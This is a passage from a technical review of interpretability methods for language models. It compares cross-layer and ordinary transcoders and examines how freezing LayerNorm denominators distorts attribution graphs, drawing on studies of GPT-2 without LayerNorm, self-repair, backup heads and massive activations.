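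The longer post on this work attributes the shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Concatenating four equally long vectors gives a vector only twice as long as each, so writing to extra layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder produced conflicting graphs of how the model continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The graph from ordinary transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features at −0.7 times their value changed the prediction to "selling",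 and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no such features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had only memorised the licence. They acknowledge that they can't be certain which graph is right without knowing the model's true mechanism.

Ordinary transcoders have faithfulness problems too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the Jacobians of MLPs with those of their replacements, which tests whether both respond similarly to small changes. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, six public transcoders had cosine similarities 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a small selection of the MLP's own neurons. Almost all of the transcoders' similarity came from features that closely resemble single neurons. The remaining features had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in most layers.

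Output accuracy does not show which type is more faithful. In the handmade network, the two types had similar accuracy even though only one had learned the real steps. Their accuracy was also similar throughout the tests in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), which used them to replace MLPs in an image model. Both types kept the model's accuracy close to the original when they replaced only its late MLPs, and both did worse when they replaced every MLP at every position.

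### Random networks and random features

A plausible graph is better evidence if the same method doesn't produce equally plausible graphs for an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison routinely. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics made a dead salmon appear to respond to social scenes. The paper surveys earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and circuit discovery and causal abstraction produced explanations of random networks. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

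For attribution graphs, this control would test something different from an intervention. The edges of a random network's graph would also add up to each feature's preactivation, and its direct edges would also pass an ablation test, because both results follow from the arithmetic. Such a graph could therefore describe the random network accurately. The control is most useful for testing the labels, the explanation a researcher builds from them, and scores such as completeness or the number of important links. Farnik and colleagues used a control of this kind for the links between their paired autoencoders.

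Another control randomises the features and leaves the model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed fixed at random values. One version with a random decoder explained 27% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for a fully trained autoencoder. But on a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features, it scored 0.49 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.53. The best partly random versions came within 1% to 3% of the trained ones on that test. An intervention can therefore have the intended effect even when training has not found the directions that the model uses.

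## How much of the error comes from normalisation?

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen denominators explain why their replacement models predict effect sizes so badly, but their comparison also changed the MLPs. Other researchers have isolated normalisation by removing it, freezing it or recording its denominator during an intervention, in studies of attention heads, single neurons and raw residual-stream coordinates. None studied the learned features in an attribution graph, so their percentages do not apply directly to its edges.

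### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained the four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to work without LayerNorm's division. They replaced each normalisation layer with

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is an average standard deviation, fixed for all tokens and prompts, whereas the frozen denominator in an attribution graph comes from one token on one prompt. A model with FakeLN layers is linear at its normalisation steps on every input, so a direct virtual weight between two features would be the complete link between them.

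Replacing all the normalisation layers at once damaged the models irreparably. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced them one at a time and trained the model on web text between replacements so that it could adapt. They started with the layers before the MLPs, then replaced those that feed the queries, keys and values, and ended with the final one. They also added a penalty that pushed the residual stream's standard deviation towards the same value at every token, so that a single average would fit better.

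Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning took 300 to 800 training steps and used 0.3% to 1% as much data as the original training. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had earlier removed it from GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens, about three times as many as the new procedure needs for that model.

The table gives each model's loss on a filtered set of test texts (lower is better). The models in the middle column had the same amount of extra training but kept their LayerNorm.

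| Model | Original | Retrained with LayerNorm | Retrained without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Results after removal were worse than those in the middle column by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and 0.01 to 0.02 in the two larger ones. Longer training did not eliminate this difference.

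These averages leave out some rare failures because the filter dropped texts with tokens that never occur in the web text used for retraining. On the unfiltered texts, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, although its median loss was only slightly above the original's. Nearly all of the increase came from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can do without it.

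### An error of about half

Baroni and colleagues then used the models to measure the error in direct logit attribution, which freezes the final LayerNorm's denominator. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's attribution for the correct next token with its true direct effect. They measured the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the final LayerNorm.

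Averaged over 1,000 text sequences, the gap between the frozen-denominator estimate and the true effect of removing the head was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In the model that had extra training but kept LayerNorm, the gap was 58%. Without LayerNorm it was necessarily zero, because the two calculations are then identical. The 49% gap shows how poorly a frozen denominator can predict the effect of removing a head, even when no other nonlinear step lies between the head and the logit.

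Part of this error may be harmless because the comparison uses the logit of one token. Unless the logits are first centred on their average, part of the change caused by rescaling the stream is a shift shared by all tokens, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A typical feature also makes up a much smaller part of the stream than a head does, so removing it should change the denominator less. But many features also contribute less to any one logit, so the error could still be large relative to their effect.

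### Attribution patching did not improve

Removing LayerNorm did not detectably improve the accuracy of attribution patching. Neel Nanda, who introduced the technique, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" because its true gradient ignores any change along the direction of the stream. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which the model must choose between two names. They replaced the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small with its value from another prompt, then compared the true effects with the gradient's estimates. The improvement from removing LayerNorm, averaged over layers, was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

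The accompanying post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes that other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, must be the main limit. This may also help explain why RelP, which changes the rules for both LayerNorm and the MLPs, predicted such effects better than the gradient did. Baroni and colleagues' result suggests the MLP rule mattered more than the LayerNorm rule.

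The two results are compatible because they concern different paths. Attribution patching sends a gradient through all the later layers of the model, where errors from attention and the MLPs can be much larger than those from normalisation. Direct logit attribution follows a path that includes only the final normalisation. A direct edge in a feature graph is more like direct logit attribution, because it doesn't pass through any MLP and the usual tests of direct edges also freeze attention. Longer paths through the graph are more like attribution patching.

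### What removal changed inside the models

The retrained models differ from ordinary ones in ways that matter for attribution. One difference concerns confidence neurons, also known as entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP and have large output weights. Their output lies mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on the differences between logits. They mainly change the length of the residual stream, which causes the final normalisation layer to widen or narrow the gaps between all the logits and makes the model more or less confident.

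An attribution graph cannot show this effect. With the final denominator frozen, such a neuron has an edge of almost zero to every output token. It resembles the long vector C in the earlier example, which weakened a target without writing anything that the target reads. A feature that wrote in the same directions as the neuron would also have edges of almost zero.

Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. Replacing their activations with an average value raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. That model was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, which is lower when the probabilities are more concentrated, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. They think the neurons' lost effect is probably not the only cause.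 Ordinary retraining with LayerNorm also weakened these neurons, which they could not explain.

The other difference is at the first token of a text. In the original GPT-2 Medium, an attention head in layer 3 makes the residual stream at this token grow from a length of about 500 to about 3,600, far longer than at other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Many heads in ordinary models give the first token a large share of their attention, a pattern known as an attention sink. Without LayerNorm, the fraction of heads that give it at least 30% fell from 55% to 45%. The extra training penalty encourages equal lengths, but the first token changed in the same way in runs without it.

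A model retrained without LayerNorm therefore differs from the original in more than the missing layers, because retraining also removed some of the behaviour that a frozen denominator approximates poorly. Baroni and colleagues say the new models can stand in for the originals only with caution. They started applying the method to the Pythia models but did not finish, and their conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list removing LayerNorm from models beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question.

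### Self-repair after removing a head

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda estimated the final normalisation layer's contribution to self-repair, the way a model compensates for the loss of an attention head, at around 30%. This figure should be interpreted with some caution.

They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured how much less the correct token's logit fell than expected from the head's direct effect. They subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs from this difference, and attributed the remainder to the denominator of the final normalisation layer. For each head, they used only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest.

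They then divided the remainder by the head's direct effect on each token, clipped each result to between 0% and 100%, and averaged the results. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models. Without clipping, a few tokens with extreme ratios dominated the average.

The average can be 30% even if rescaling rarely offsets about a third of a head's effect. If rescaling outweighs the head's whole direct effect on three tokens out of ten, and makes no difference or works the other way on the other seven, the capped average is 30%, although no single token is close to it. Rushing and Nanda mention this reading and treat the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. In places they describe it as 30% of all self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect.

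The figure is roughly in line with Baroni and colleagues' result. If rescaling offsets 30% of a head's contribution, the true effect is 70% of the frozen estimate, so the estimate exceeds the true effect by 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The two studies used different tokens and ways of removing a head, so the match may be partly luck.

The way a head is removed affects how often the final LayerNorm denominator shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text reduced the denominator on 91% of the selected tokens. Replacing it with an average reduced the denominator on 99%, and setting it to zero reduced it on 100%. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zeros in such experiments.

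### Swaps instead of deletions

The final denominator matters much less if an experiment replaces an activation with its value on an input that has the opposite answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong answers. The researchers moved these neurons' activations towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and in some runs far beyond them, then measured how the contributions of later neurons changed.

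Some later neurons' contributions to the right answer changed from negative to positive. A change in the denominator alone cannot cause this, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. For one such neuron in each of three models, Ahmad and colleagues recorded the final denominator and calculated that it could explain at most 0.6% of the change for a normal swap and 4.5% for the most extreme one. In half of the cases they tabulated, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

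Deleting an important component usually shortens the stream, but replacing it with another vector may leave the stream's length unchanged or even increase it. In the running example, flipping the sign of B left the denominator unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not apply to deletions. Their calculation also covers only the final normalisation layer, so changes in earlier denominators could still have affected what later neurons computed.

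### Finding backup heads

Freezing denominators can make some experiments clearer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a circuit in GPT-2 Small in which three heads copy the correct name to the end of a sentence. Removing all three only lowers the correct name's lead over the other name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight known backup heads take over.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues delete each of the other 141 heads twice, first in the intact model and then in a model without the three main heads. They score each head by how much the size of its effect grows between the two deletions. A backup should have little effect in the intact model and a much larger one when the main heads are missing.

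The measure of success was the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen head of another kind. This was 0.941 with ordinary normalisation. Freezing every LayerNorm denominator at its value in the intact model, in all the runs with deleted heads, raised the probability to 0.983. Freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts as well gave 0.978.

The known backups kept 81% of their growth when the denominators were held constant, so most of their response does not depend on rescaling. The other heads' average growth fell from about zero to clearly below zero. Rescaling had been making these unrelated heads look more important after the deletion, which made them harder to distinguish from the backups.

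Freezing the normalisation denominators can improve the ranking of backup heads without improving the prediction of the model's output. The real model rescales its activations when it loses three heads, so a prediction of its output has to include that effect. Freezing is useful for identifying heads that respond in ways other than this rescaling.

### Deleting massive activations

A frozen denominator should be least accurate when one part of the residual stream makes up most of its length. The extreme case is massive activations, which are a few coordinates, often at the first token, with values orders of magnitude larger than usual.

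Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that combine ordinary attention layers with layers that use less compute by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text so far. They zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates at the input to every ordinary attention layer. In one version, the normalisation layer then recomputed its denominator, and in the other it kept the original value.

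In the earlier example with the stream (3, 4, 12), ordinary deletion of the 12 recomputes the length, which makes the two small coordinates 2.6 times as large after normalisation. Deletion with a frozen denominator keeps the old length, so it removes the 12 without changing the other two.

The table shows percentage accuracy on four tasks that require finding information in a text, for two models, with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. "Recomputed" and "frozen" describe the denominator after the deletion.

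| Task | 340M, no deletion | 340M, recomputed | 340M, frozen | 1.3B, no deletion | 1.3B, recomputed | 1.3B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 38.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 64.8 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| SWDE | 30.5 | 2.3 | 29.7 | 53.1 | 41.4 | 19.5 |
| SQuAD | 27.3 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 37.5 |
| NQ | 19.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 11.7 | 21.1 |
| **Mean** | **28.9** | **4.5** | **15.2** | **47.1** | **28.9** | **22.3** |

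Freezing the denominator reduced the average drop in accuracy in the smaller model but increased it in the larger one. Nearly two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from SWDE, where accuracy returned almost to normal. In the larger model, accuracy fell most on SWDE. Freezing helped both models on NQ. With only two models and such uneven results across tasks, the opposite averages are weak evidence that the effect depends on model size.

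In both models, accuracy stayed well below normal when the denominator was frozen, so rescaling cannot account for all of the loss. But freezing it changed mean accuracy by about 11 points in one model and 7 in the other, in opposite directions. Predictions made with a frozen denominator could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of this deletion.

Su and colleagues froze the denominator only where they made the deletion and let all later normalisation layers respond, whereas an attribution graph freezes the denominator in every normalisation layer. The deletions were also far more drastic than removing a typical feature. In the smaller model, the combined length of the four next-largest coordinates was usually only about 7% of that of the four deleted ones. The experiment is most relevant to features that write to these massive coordinates, and to graphs with important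 edges from the first token.

### How to test a feature graph

None of these experiments measures how much error frozen denominators cause in a feature graph of a real language model. The closest result for features comes from the eight-layer toy network without attention, where changes in the denominator dominated the error only in the first layer after an intervention. Baroni and colleagues suggested in 2025 that sparse feature circuits might benefit from models without LayerNorm, but left this to future work.

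For a direct edge between two features at the same token, the test needs no new experiment. The removal formula gives the exact change in the target's preactivation from the length of the source's contribution and its dot product with the stream, both of which can be measured in a single run of the model. A program could compare this exact change with the frozen prediction for every such edge in an existing graph.

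Longer paths require running the model with a changed feature. To separate the error from normalisation from the transcoders' errors, one would make the same change in four versions of the model, all with frozen attention.

| | Denominators frozen | Denominators recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcoders in place of MLPs** | Local replacement model | Errors from transcoders only |
| **Original MLPs** | Errors from freezing only | Original model |

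Ameisen and colleagues compared the original model with the local replacement model, which both replaces the MLPs with transcoders and freezes the normalisation denominators. Testing each change separately would show how much it contributes to the error. Suppose an intervention raises a later feature's activation by 6 in the original model and by 10 in the local replacement model. If the original MLPs with frozen denominators give 8, and the transcoders with recomputed denominators give 7, then freezing alone causes an error of 2 and the transcoders alone cause an error of 1. The remaining error of 1 appears only when both changes are made, for instance because a wrongly scaled input pushes a transcoder feature across its threshold.

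Gong and colleagues' technique of recording and reusing denominators would supply the bottom left version. The results would need to separate deletions from swaps and sign flips, since the experiments on heads and neurons suggest that their errors are very different. They should also separate groups of features from single features, and the first token from the rest.

Another option is to train transcoders on a GPT-2 model without LayerNorm and on the matching model that kept it, then compare how well their graphs predict interventions. The first model has no LayerNorm denominators to cause error in its graphs. But any difference could also come from the new transcoders, the inactive confidence neurons or the altered first token, so this test would be less direct than changing the normalisation step within one model.
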